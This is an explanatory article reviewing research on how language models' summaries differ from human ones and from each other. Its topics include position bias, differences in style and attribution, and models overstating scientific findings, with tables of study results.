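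The third column comes from a separate test, in which models rated the questions directly without writing a summary. Their ratings often differed from what their summaries kept, with correlations ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' better than its summaries did, with average correlations of about 0.49 and 0.24 on the three kinds of text with figures for both. So a model may be able to identify what a specialist wants but still leave it out of a summary. Trienes and colleagues suggest telling the model which content to prioritise, though they didn't test how well that works.

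### People disagree too

The experts' low agreement on astrophysics and related work makes it hard to call any selection wrong. People also differ when they write summaries instead of rating questions, as researchers found long before current models existed. Van Halteren and Teufel compared many people's summaries of the same text by dividing them into small units of content. Nenkova and Passonneau's pyramid method uses such disagreement to score summaries, giving each fact a weight equal to the number of people who included it.

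Suppose four people summarise the night bus report. All four mention the cost, two mention the number of passengers and one mentions the local firm, so these facts have weights of 4, 2 and 1. A new summary that includes the cost and the firm gets 5 points. The best two facts would have given it 6, so its score is 5/6, or about 0.83. It loses little for including the firm instead of the number of passengers, but would have lost much more for omitting the cost.

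Zhou and colleagues cite the pyramid method to support their word counts, but they replace several people with one model writing at several lengths. That substitution can affect the results. When they compared rankings of important words, the language models grouped together, and human summaries fell between them and older methods, such as taking the first words of the article. *References Matter* found that people's summaries also vary more than models' do. A reader who consults three models may therefore get less variety than from three colleagues, and the models' agreement shouldn't count as three independent opinions about what matters.

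### Where a fact appears in the source

Whether a model keeps a fact can depend on where it appears in the source as well as on its content. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) traced pairs of neighbouring words from summaries back to where they occurred in the source. They tested GPT-3.5, two Llama 2 models, Mistral-7B, XGen-7B and Flan-UL2 on ten collections, including news, dialogues, scientific papers and government reports. The models' word pairs came disproportionately from the first fifth of the source.

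The models favoured the opening of a text more strongly than people who had summarised the same texts. Some preference for the opening is sensible, because news writers usually put the important facts first. A second experiment looked only at the part of a long document that the model could read, and found that sentences from the first and last tenths contributed more to the summary than the rest. The pattern was clearest for medical papers and television scripts.

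Ravaut and colleagues tested whether summaries got worse when the important information came later in the text, and found a stronger effect in some models than in others. For long documents, the correlation between the information's position and the summary's ROUGE score averaged −0.32 for Mistral-7B and −0.10 for GPT-3.5, so Mistral was probably more likely to omit a fact deep in a long report. On shorter texts, scores that compare a summary with human-written ones usually fell as the important information moved later. Scores from SummaC, which checks whether the source supports the summary, generally didn't. This would fit a model that omits later facts more often but doesn't misstate them more often.

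Studies of natural documents can't fully separate a fact's position from its importance, because writers choose the order. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) avoids this problem by varying the order of the source articles. Ma used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with one article in each set supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with an instruction to represent all sides fairly.

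Summaries were more similar to the article that came first, which scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher on BERTScore than articles in second or third place. Position accounted for 4% to 7% of the variation in BERTScore, with no detectable difference between second and third place. It had no significant effect on ROUGE or SummaC. Because wording as well as facts affects BERTScore, the result doesn't show that summaries kept more facts from the first article. The effect is small, but the articles were the same each time, so their order must have caused it.

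Anyone comparing two models on several documents should therefore give both the documents in the same order, and preferably repeat the test in other orders. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026. Ravaut and colleagues used models that could read far less text at once than current ones, so the effect sizes they reported are probably out of date.

### Scoring policy documents

More recent models also differ in what they judge a document to be about. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, gave several models documents about AI policy. Grok typically put more than 70% of its weight on one policy area per document, and more than 80% in over a third of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several goals. In a Biden administration rule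 on which countries could buy advanced American AI technology, for example, ChatGPT and Claude picked out the cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok treated the rule mainly as an export control.

The models were scoring documents, not summarising them. The underlying study, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), is a Harvard working paper by the same four researchers. Its appendix, *Policy Attributes and Rubrics*, reproduces the instructions. A model had to score each document from 0 to 100 on a long list of criteria, such as whether it required safety testing or protected whistleblowers. These scores were combined into five totals. The main collection had 91 policies, and the researchers checked the pattern on another 883 documents.

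The appendix gives scores for five documents. These are for the AI section of the 2026 US defence authorisation act:

| Policy area | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 55.75 | 62.5 | 59 |
| Safety and security | 46 | 43.75 | 19 |
| Economic resilience | 28.25 | 37.5 | 24 |
| Civil and human rights | 7 | 20.83 | 5 |
| Antitrust | 7.25 | 7.5 | 0 |
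| Top area's share of the total | 39% | 36% | 55% |

All three models gave national security their highest score, and by similar amounts. They differ on what else the act does, especially on safety. The contrast between the models is less consistent in the other examples. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Claude put 63% of its total on antitrust, while GPT-5.2 and Grok each put 56% there. Claude also had the most concentrated scores for an executive order on AI exports. Grok passed 70% on only one of the five documents, a California AI safety law.

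Chance could explain why Grok differs on a single document, but not why it differs in the same direction across hundreds. Carvão and colleagues say the cause could be training, product design or hidden instructions, and they warn that an update could change the pattern.

Spreading the weight is not clearly better. The researchers' benchmark is a program that relies on cosine similarity between a policy and the scoring criteria, and it gives nearly everything a middling score. It gave Colorado's AI Act, which they class as a civil rights measure, 57 out of 100 for national security. None of the six commercial models gave it more than 10, and their scores seem more accurate. A model that finds a little of every criterion in a document will resemble this benchmark whether or not it has read the document well. The instructions also cut each document off at 35,000 characters, so provisions near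 the end of a long law may not have reached any of the models.

These scores are a poor guide to what the models would write in a summary. The models that Trienes and colleagues tested often rated a topic as important and then gave it little space, or did the reverse. Grok might score an export rule as almost entirely about national security and still mention its audit requirements in a 200-word summary.

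## How different the models' styles are

Two models can keep the same facts and still write them up differently. Researchers disagree about how much the models' styles differ. In a large 2026 comparison of summaries, researchers concluded that the leading models write much alike, yet programs can often identify which model wrote a text.

### Five models against human writers

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared people's summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They ran the models between March and May 2026, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026. The sources came from five collections that already included human summaries:

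- Chinese web novels, with synopses by editors
- research papers, with news articles explaining them to the public
- groups of news articles about one event, with a combined summary
- videos of conference talks, with the abstracts of the papers presented
- EU laws in 24 languages, with the official summaries

For 1,820 of these sources, three raters each read the human summary and the five models' summaries in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness (whether it captures the key information), faithfulness, coherence (whether it is well organised and easy to read) and conciseness. Then they ranked all six. Of 787 applicants, 167 qualified as raters because their scores on a set of trial summaries were similar to specialists' scores.

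The raters ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 came closest to the human writers. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT's and Claude's scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

Liu and colleagues also had the five models judge summaries of all 11,499 sources, excluding each model's judgments of its own summaries. The human summaries won 70% to 95% of these comparisons. The table shows how many points the human summaries led each model's by, with a minus sign where the model's led.

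| Model | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.49 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.10 |

These scores don't suggest that the models write alike. Gemini scored about 0.35 points higher than Qwen on conciseness, which is roughly the average lead that humans had on informativeness.

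Some of the human writers had an unfair advantage. Someone who writes an abstract knows the whole paper, for example, while the models had only the talk. Liu and colleagues had 81 people write 120 new summaries from the same sources and instructions as the models, mainly to rule out human summaries that the models might have seen in training. This also largely removed the unfair advantage, yet the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly in all five collections.

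### Why earlier studies preferred the models

Pu, Gao and Wan reported in 2023 that people preferred models' summaries to human ones, and declared conventional research on summarisation unnecessary. Also in 2023, Tam and colleagues found that models' news summaries were more factually consistent than the human summaries supplied with the articles. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues rated models as broadly comparable to freelance writers.

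Liu and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict. Readers who give one overall preference may reward fluent prose and overlook missing content. Model judges may favour text like their own. Checking summaries only against the source penalises human writers for including true background information, which they often add on purpose.

The evidence for this last explanation comes from the research papers. When Liu and colleagues checked claims against the paper alone, the human-written news articles scored 0.69 and the models scored between 0.72 and 0.75. When they included evidence from the web, the human articles scored higher than the models. The instructions for rating faithfulness also let raters accept claims that outside references supported, which is a looser standard than requiring support from the source. Judged against the source alone, the journalists were less faithful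 than the models, even where their claims were correct.

This explains only part of the conflict. In the other four collections, including the news articles, human summaries led by about 0.06 even when the source was the only evidence. Overall preferences can't fully explain the conflict either, because the raters' final ranking was itself an overall preference and the human summaries won it easily. Scoring the four qualities first may have made the raters pay more attention to content, but no group ranked the summaries without scoring them first. The earlier studies also used older models and different human writers, which could matter just as much.

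### Vocabulary, sentences and order

Liu and colleagues compared styles by calculating seven measures for every summary, two of which concern vocabulary. The simpler one divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "The trial cost twice its budget and the trial ends in March" has 12 words, 10 of them different, so it scores 0.83. Longer texts score lower because words recur, so this measure favoured the human summaries, which were shorter. The other measure avoids this by averaging the ratio over stretches of 50 words, and people still scored 0.06 to 0.21 higher than the models. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also found that people use a wider range of words and phrases.

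Two more measures describe sentence structure. Sentence depth is the number of grammatical links between a sentence's main word and the word furthest down the structure. In "the bus ran", "the" depends on "bus" and "bus" depends on "ran", so the depth is two. A clause inside another clause adds more links. The other measure counts the modifiers attached to each noun, such as "six-month" and "night bus" in "six-month night bus trial". The human summaries had deeper sentences and more modifiers per noun.

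The most relevant measure for emphasis drift is how closely a summary follows the order of its source. A program matches each sentence of the summary to the passage that shares the most words with it, then compares the two orders using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the source's order}-\text{pairs in the reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A summary of the night bus report might give claims 7, 1, 2 and 10 in that order, opening with the doubled budget. Four of the six pairs of claims are in the report's order and two are reversed, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The same claims in the order 1, 2, 7, 10 would score 1. Models scored 0.03 to 0.19 higher than people, so a model is more likely than a person to leave the doubled budget where the report put it rather than move it to the top.

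The instructions probably explain part of this, because they required the models to tell a novel's story in chronological order and to cover the parts of a research paper or talk in a fixed sequence. The original human writers had no such instructions. Liu and colleagues also tried a one-sentence prompt, but they published only the raters' preferences from that test, not the structural measures.

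On the remaining measures, people compressed the source more than the models did, and their neighbouring sentences were more similar in content. The direction of the compression result is more reliable than its size. The reported gap is at least 3% of the source's length, but the models could write at most 1,024 tokens, which is probably under 2% of a 100,000-character novel. The published figures may therefore be on an adjusted scale.

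The finding about simpler sentences may not hold for other tasks. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a GPT model's paraphrases of scientific texts had more complex syntax than the originals. Gruber (2026), a blogger, quotes an analysis in *The Economist* that found that models write longer sentences than people. A long sentence can still have simple syntax, for instance when "and" joins several short clauses.

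Liu and colleagues conclude that the models share a uniform style, which they attribute to common architectures or training methods rather than to quirks of particular models. But they did not compare the models with one another on these measures. They only showed that every model differed from people in the same direction. If people scored 0.80 for vocabulary, one model 0.70 and another 0.55, both models would score lower than people, but they would differ more from each other than the first model differed from people.

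### Identifying a model from its text

A more direct test is to train a program to identify which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all to the same prompts. They trained a text embedding model on 10,000 responses from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

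Much of the difference between the models was in their choice of words. A program could still name the right model 88.9% of the time after the punctuation was removed and the words were shuffled into random order. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". From formatting alone, such as headings and bold type, a program could name the right model 73.1% of the time.

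Sun and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini rewrite all the responses, and trained new programs to identify which model had written each original. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. Since GPT-4o mini had reworded the responses, the remaining clues must have come largely from the content and organisation of the originals.

These differences were also larger than those between repeated runs of the same model. Two responses to the same prompt scored 0.66 on a ROUGE measure of shared words when one model wrote both, and 0.50 when different models did. When four small open models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, the accuracy of identifying which model wrote a response fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

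But these were mostly answers to open requests, which give a model more freedom to choose its content than a summary does. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, using eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemma 4 and a version of DeepSeek-V4. Across 799 prompts, their program identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 56% after another model had paraphrased the texts and the researchers had removed the formatting, punctuation and opening and closing words.

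The program correctly identified which model wrote a text 95% of the time for arguments and advice, but only 39% of the time when the models had to combine four sets of notes into one text, the task closest to summarising. In that task, it still recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts and 36 of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only five of Gemma 4's, which is no better than guessing. The result for Claude may overstate the program's ability, since a program that named Claude too often would also identify all 40.

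Newer models seem to have distinct styles too. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters when plotted by style. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were further from human writers than the other two. Such plots can distort distances, so the separate clusters are better evidence than the distances between them.

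All these programs choose from a fixed list of models. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods performed as much as 70% worse on books by models they had not been trained on. Such programs therefore cannot be relied on to identify which model wrote an arbitrary summary found online.

### Shared habits and individual ones

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found both similarities and differences in how models revised student essays. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after experts commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original essays and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

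The researchers turned each draft into an embedding and plotted how far revision moved it. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. All three models moved them further and in roughly the same direction, with GPT-5 mini moving them the furthest and Claude Haiku the least.

The word counts are easier to interpret than the embeddings, which mix style with content. In their general revisions, the models cut pronouns by about 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. The students usually changed the share of each part of speech by less than 5%. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

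Some edits also changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, was told to correct only the grammar, but it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and dropped "perhaps".

A simple equation shows how models can share a direction and still be easy to tell apart. Let $h$ be the average human style, $s$ the shift that all models share and $d_m$ the individual difference of model $m$:

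$$x_m=h+s+d_m$$

The difference between a model and people is $s+d_m$, the shift shared by all the models plus that model's individual difference. If the shared shift is large, every model will differ from people in the same direction, as Liu and colleagues found. The difference between two models is $d_1-d_2$, because the human average and the shared shift cancel out. A program can tell the models apart if this difference is larger than the variation among one model's own texts. For example, if people use ten pronouns per hundred words, one model six and another four, both models use fewer pronouns than people but differ from each other.

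In the analysis that Gruber quotes, models generally used fewer commas and semicolons than people. Only Claude used more em dashes than people, while ChatGPT used the fewest of any writer in the study.

Modarres and colleagues came close to testing the equation directly. They averaged the embeddings of all eight models' responses to a prompt and subtracted that average from each response, which removes the topic and whatever the models have in common. The table shows how often their program then identified the right model.

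| Task | Embedding alone | Embedding minus the eight-model average |
|---|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 72% | 94% |
| Creative writing | 69% | 92% |
| Explanation | 55% | 87% |
| Combining notes | 26% | 53% |
| Rewriting a passage | 30% | 49% |

When the models combined notes, removing what their texts had in common doubled the program's accuracy. The models' texts therefore did differ, but the shared material had made the differences hard to detect. The program was trained on other kinds of prompt, so one trained on summaries might be more accurate still. However, readers rarely have eight models' versions of the same text to average, so they usually can't remove the common part this way.

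Training probably accounts for much of the shared shift. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and their co-workers had models continue passages that people had written. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) says of this study that models trained to follow instructions used present participle clauses ("showing that…") at two to five times the human rate. Llama models without that training were closer to human writing.

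Models can also pick up a style from one another. Sun and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. Before this training, a program could tell the two models' responses apart 96.5% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Five summaries of one paper

For an appendix to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues had the five models write an abstract of the paper, which the models could not have seen in training. All five abstracts correctly reported the main result, that human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers then checked each claim against the paper and listed eight different errors.

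| Model | What the abstract stated | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Claude came closest to human writers | GPT came closest |
| GPT-5.4 | The study controlled for a bias towards long answers | It controlled for the order of the summaries |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cohen's kappa measured the raters' agreement | Krippendorff's alpha did |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight measures of style | Seven |
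| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A fact-checking method called FactCheck | FaStFact |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Self-judging mainly raises scores for informativeness and faithfulness | It mainly affects coherence and conciseness |
| Qwen3.5 | The human lead was largest on one fact-checking method, at 0.08 to 0.13 | No such figures for that method |
| Kimi-K2.5 | GPT and Claude had nearly identical styles | No comparison between particular models |

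Most of these errors would be hard to spot without the paper, because they replace a detail with something equally plausible. The errors also differ between models, which matters for anyone combining several models' summaries. But each model wrote only one abstract of one paper, and a second run of GPT-5.4, for example, might have produced different mistakes or none. The errors therefore can't be taken as typical of the models that made them.

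Whether Gemini was wrong about self-judging is also debatable. When Liu and colleagues included the models' verdicts on their own work, the models gained an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness relative to human summaries, 0.08 on coherence, 0.07 on conciseness and 0.06 on informativeness. The paper stresses coherence and conciseness because those are the only measures on which the change put a model ahead of the human writers. Gemini was wrong about informativeness, but the paper's figures support what it said about faithfulness.

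## Scientific findings: summaries that claim more than the study did

An overly broad claim is harder to catch than the errors in those five abstracts, such as a wrong name for a statistic, which are easy to confirm with the paper at hand. Suppose a trial finds that a drug helped 300 adults over six months, and a summary reports that the drug helps patients. The drug and the benefit both come from the source, but the summary omits that the finding covers only 300 adults over six months. This is overgeneralisation, a form of content drift in which a summary states a finding more broadly than the source does.

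Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They chose four of the models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. The original texts were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, plus 100 full medical articles.

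### Three ways to broaden a finding

The study looked for three changes:

1. A claim about particular people or amounts becomes a claim about a whole category. In one trial, hip and knee patients who took aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations.
2. The past tense becomes the present. An abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of early heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
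3. A description becomes a recommendation. An abstract said its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

Linguists call a statement such as "Children like sweets" a generic because it describes a whole category without specifying whether it applies to some, most or all of its members.

Two experts read every text and marked its conclusions as general if they included at least one of the three kinds of claim, and as restricted otherwise. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with the experts (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). The coders recorded only whether a text contained a general claim, not whether the evidence justified it.

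### Two ways to count

The net count is the number of summaries that contain a general conclusion minus the number of abstracts that do. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one. When DeepSeek summarised them under an instruction to be accurate, 87 of its summaries contained one, an excess of 67 percentage points.

The case-by-case count pairs each summary with its own source, and includes only summaries that became general when the source was restricted. Some summaries go the other way and narrow a general claim. The two counts are related:

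$$\text{net excess}=\text{summaries broadened}-\text{summaries narrowed}$$

DeepSeek broadened 67 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed none, so its net count is also 67. Only 80 of the abstracts were restricted to begin with, so it broadened 84% of those it could have. Llama 2 broadened 43 and narrowed 17, and its net count of 26 leaves out more than half of its 60 changes.

The table shows the net excess on the medical abstracts, in percentage points. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee report no result for that prompt.

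| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 31 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The results range from −1 to 20 points for the Claude models and from 56 to 73 for Llama 3.3, but the ranking of the models depends on the prompt. DeepSeek did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt but far worse with the accuracy prompt.

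Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more. The clearest case is Llama, which went from 31 points to 69 with the same settings. The GPT models got steadily worse up to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo.

They also report that the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. That seems too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened the claims in 22 abstracts and narrowed them in two. If changes in either direction had been equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in 28,000 tries. In the published test, a larger regression that also adjusted for prompt, temperature and repeat runs, the result fell just short of significance. The Claude models did better than most of their rivals, but the newer versions did broaden claims.

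The percentages are limited in what they mean because nearly all the excess came from medical abstracts, and all the results for newer models come from medical texts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's excess was 30 summaries on the medical abstracts and three on the other 100, while Llama 2's was 31 and −5. Of those other 100 abstracts, 88 already contained a general conclusion, which left little to broaden.

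The other is that the score largely depends on tense. The study breaks down the changes by kind for the four older models, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of broadened summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This is because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations normally are too, so a text with any of the three kinds of claim has a present-tense claim. Changes to generics were even more frequent than changes of tense (51 against 41 for GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt), but some of them occurred where the abstract already counted as general. Top medical journals usually report results in the past tense, so a model that writes "reduces" for "reduced" will score badly on their abstracts even if it changes nothing else.

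### An accuracy instruction that backfired

Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* reports that the simple prompt asked each model to "provide a summary of the main findings". The step-by-step prompt, which added advice to "take a deep breath", made no significant difference overall, although that phrase had improved accuracy on other tasks in earlier research. The accuracy prompt told the model to stay faithful to the source and introduce no inaccuracies, but it nearly doubled the odds of a general conclusion.

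That overall effect only just passed the study's threshold for significance, but some of the individual changes were large. DeepSeek went from 46 general summaries to 87. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fell from 31 to 24. That drop could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the prompt didn't make Claude worse.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop. They say this remains untested. The result also comes from a single wording of the request for accuracy, and another wording might work differently.

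Temperature had a bigger effect. At zero, the odds of a general conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half the summaries at 0.7 drew a general conclusion, about 19% would do so at zero. The researchers collected only 400 summaries at zero, and most people use chatbots through websites that don't offer the setting.

### Models against expert summaries

The study compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more general than the articles, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds ratio between models and experts was 4.85.

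Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\text{odds ratio}=\frac{\text{odds for the models}}{\text{odds for the experts}}=4.85$$

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes chatbots as nearly five times as likely as people to generalise. This is true of the odds, which were 4.85 times as high, but it makes the difference in the number of summaries seem larger than it is. If a third of the experts' summaries contained a general conclusion, their odds would be 1 to 2, or 0.5. Multiplying by 4.85 gives about 2.43, which corresponds to 71% of the models' summaries, roughly double the experts' share. The figure of 39 times for Llama 3.3, which Times Higher Education repeated, has the same problem. With the simple prompt, 89 of its summaries were general, about four and a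 half times as many as the 20 general abstracts.

The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 3.06 to 7.70, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This odds ratio is an average, and individual models varied widely, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Results also varied between runs of the same model. When ChatGPT-4 summarised the same articles three times, its odds ratios were about 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5.

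The experts were writing for other doctors, who have reason to want a trial's limits spelled out, but the study didn't ask the models to write for doctors. A comparison with university press officers, who have more incentive to exaggerate, might have made the models look better.

### Preference training as a possible cause

Peters and Chin-Yee think preference training may be responsible. Raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely useful to precise answers full of conditions, and a model trained on their ratings would then learn to leave the conditions out. This is plausible, since preference training changes summaries in other ways, but they didn't test it. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after the training.

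As support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, which overgeneralised less than most of the newer models, was still a research preview when they tested it, so OpenAI may not have finished tuning it. This is weak evidence because it rests on one model, and a preview model may already have had preference training. According to Utrecht University, Chin-Yee also suggests that models learn to overgeneralise from their training texts, because scientists often do so themselves. Both explanations could be right.

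### When a general statement is acceptable

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study judges summaries against abstracts, which are short and the most cautious part of a paper. Discussion sections routinely make broader claims, and readers expect a summary to help them make sense of a finding, which takes some generalising. On this view, the study measured how closely models follow the wording of abstracts, and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

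Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this in their paper, writing that general claims are often justified and that readers want to know what a result means for them now. But they reply that someone who asks only for a summary should get claims exactly as general as the source's. The comparison with full articles also supports their position, because the models' summaries were still more general even though full articles have discussion sections.

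The objection is stronger against the percentages than against some of the examples. One abstract concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option", dropping the placebo, the doses and the 26 weeks, and adding a claim of safety that wasn't in the conclusion it was summarising. In another case, researchers reported that a procedure on leg veins was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called it safe and effective, though surgeons can perform an operation successfully without curing the patient. These changes could mislead a doctor whatever tense the summary used. Yet the score counts them the same as ChatGPT-3.5's change from "did not" to "does not" in the coffee summary, so it can't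 show how many of the broadened summaries would matter to a reader.

A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested how people read such statements. It showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. Each finding appeared as a plain generic ("statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people). ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were given the same questions 50 times each.

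Across all groups, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points and hedging lowered it by 0.30. Tense therefore affects how broadly readers interpret a claim, but it affects some readers more than others. The table shows how each group differed from laypeople.

| Group | Rating of generics, compared with laypeople | Further change when the claim was in the past tense, compared with laypeople |
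|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.28 |

Psychologists took the past tense as a much stronger limit on how widely a finding applies than laypeople did, while the two models gave it less weight than laypeople. This weakens the case for one remedy proposed in the 2025 study, that developers make models report results in the past tense. Doing so would sharply lower the score, but many lay readers would still take the finding to apply widely. The sentence "Dulaglutide was an effective and safe treatment" also leaves out the same details as the version with "is".

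Peters and colleagues also asked people and language models which wording best reports a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense and only 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, while DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests".

Only 6% of people think a plain general statement is the right way to report one result, which supports the original study's concern. But 64% prefer wording like "the study suggests", which the original study would count as an error. It classified Llama 3.3's sentence about enoxaparin as an overgeneralisation even though the sentence began with those words.

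The follow-up did not test whether models write generics because they rate them highly, since neither model in it wrote any summaries. Models' ratings of which topics matter were a poor guide to what they put in their summaries, and the same may be true of their ratings of generics.

### Certainty in newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2025 test on models from late 2025 or 2026. Grawitch used the same three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise the article reporting that test, and the summaries didn't reliably broaden its findings. Grawitch notes that a trial with one article is only anecdotal evidence.

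The closest systematic evidence is about changes in certainty, such as "may cause" becoming "causes", rather than changes in breadth, such as "these patients" becoming "patients". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version of each finding was more certain, without labels showing which was the original. Its judgements matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual's did (rank correlations of 0.47 and 0.34), though people agreed only weakly with one another.

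These are the results for the news versions:

| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, while Gemini and all three Claude models raised it more often, to varying extents. A reader who compared GPT's summary with Gemini's could easily think that the studies had reached firmer or weaker conclusions. The judge was a GPT model, but an older scoring program that isn't a language model ranked the GPT versions in the same order.

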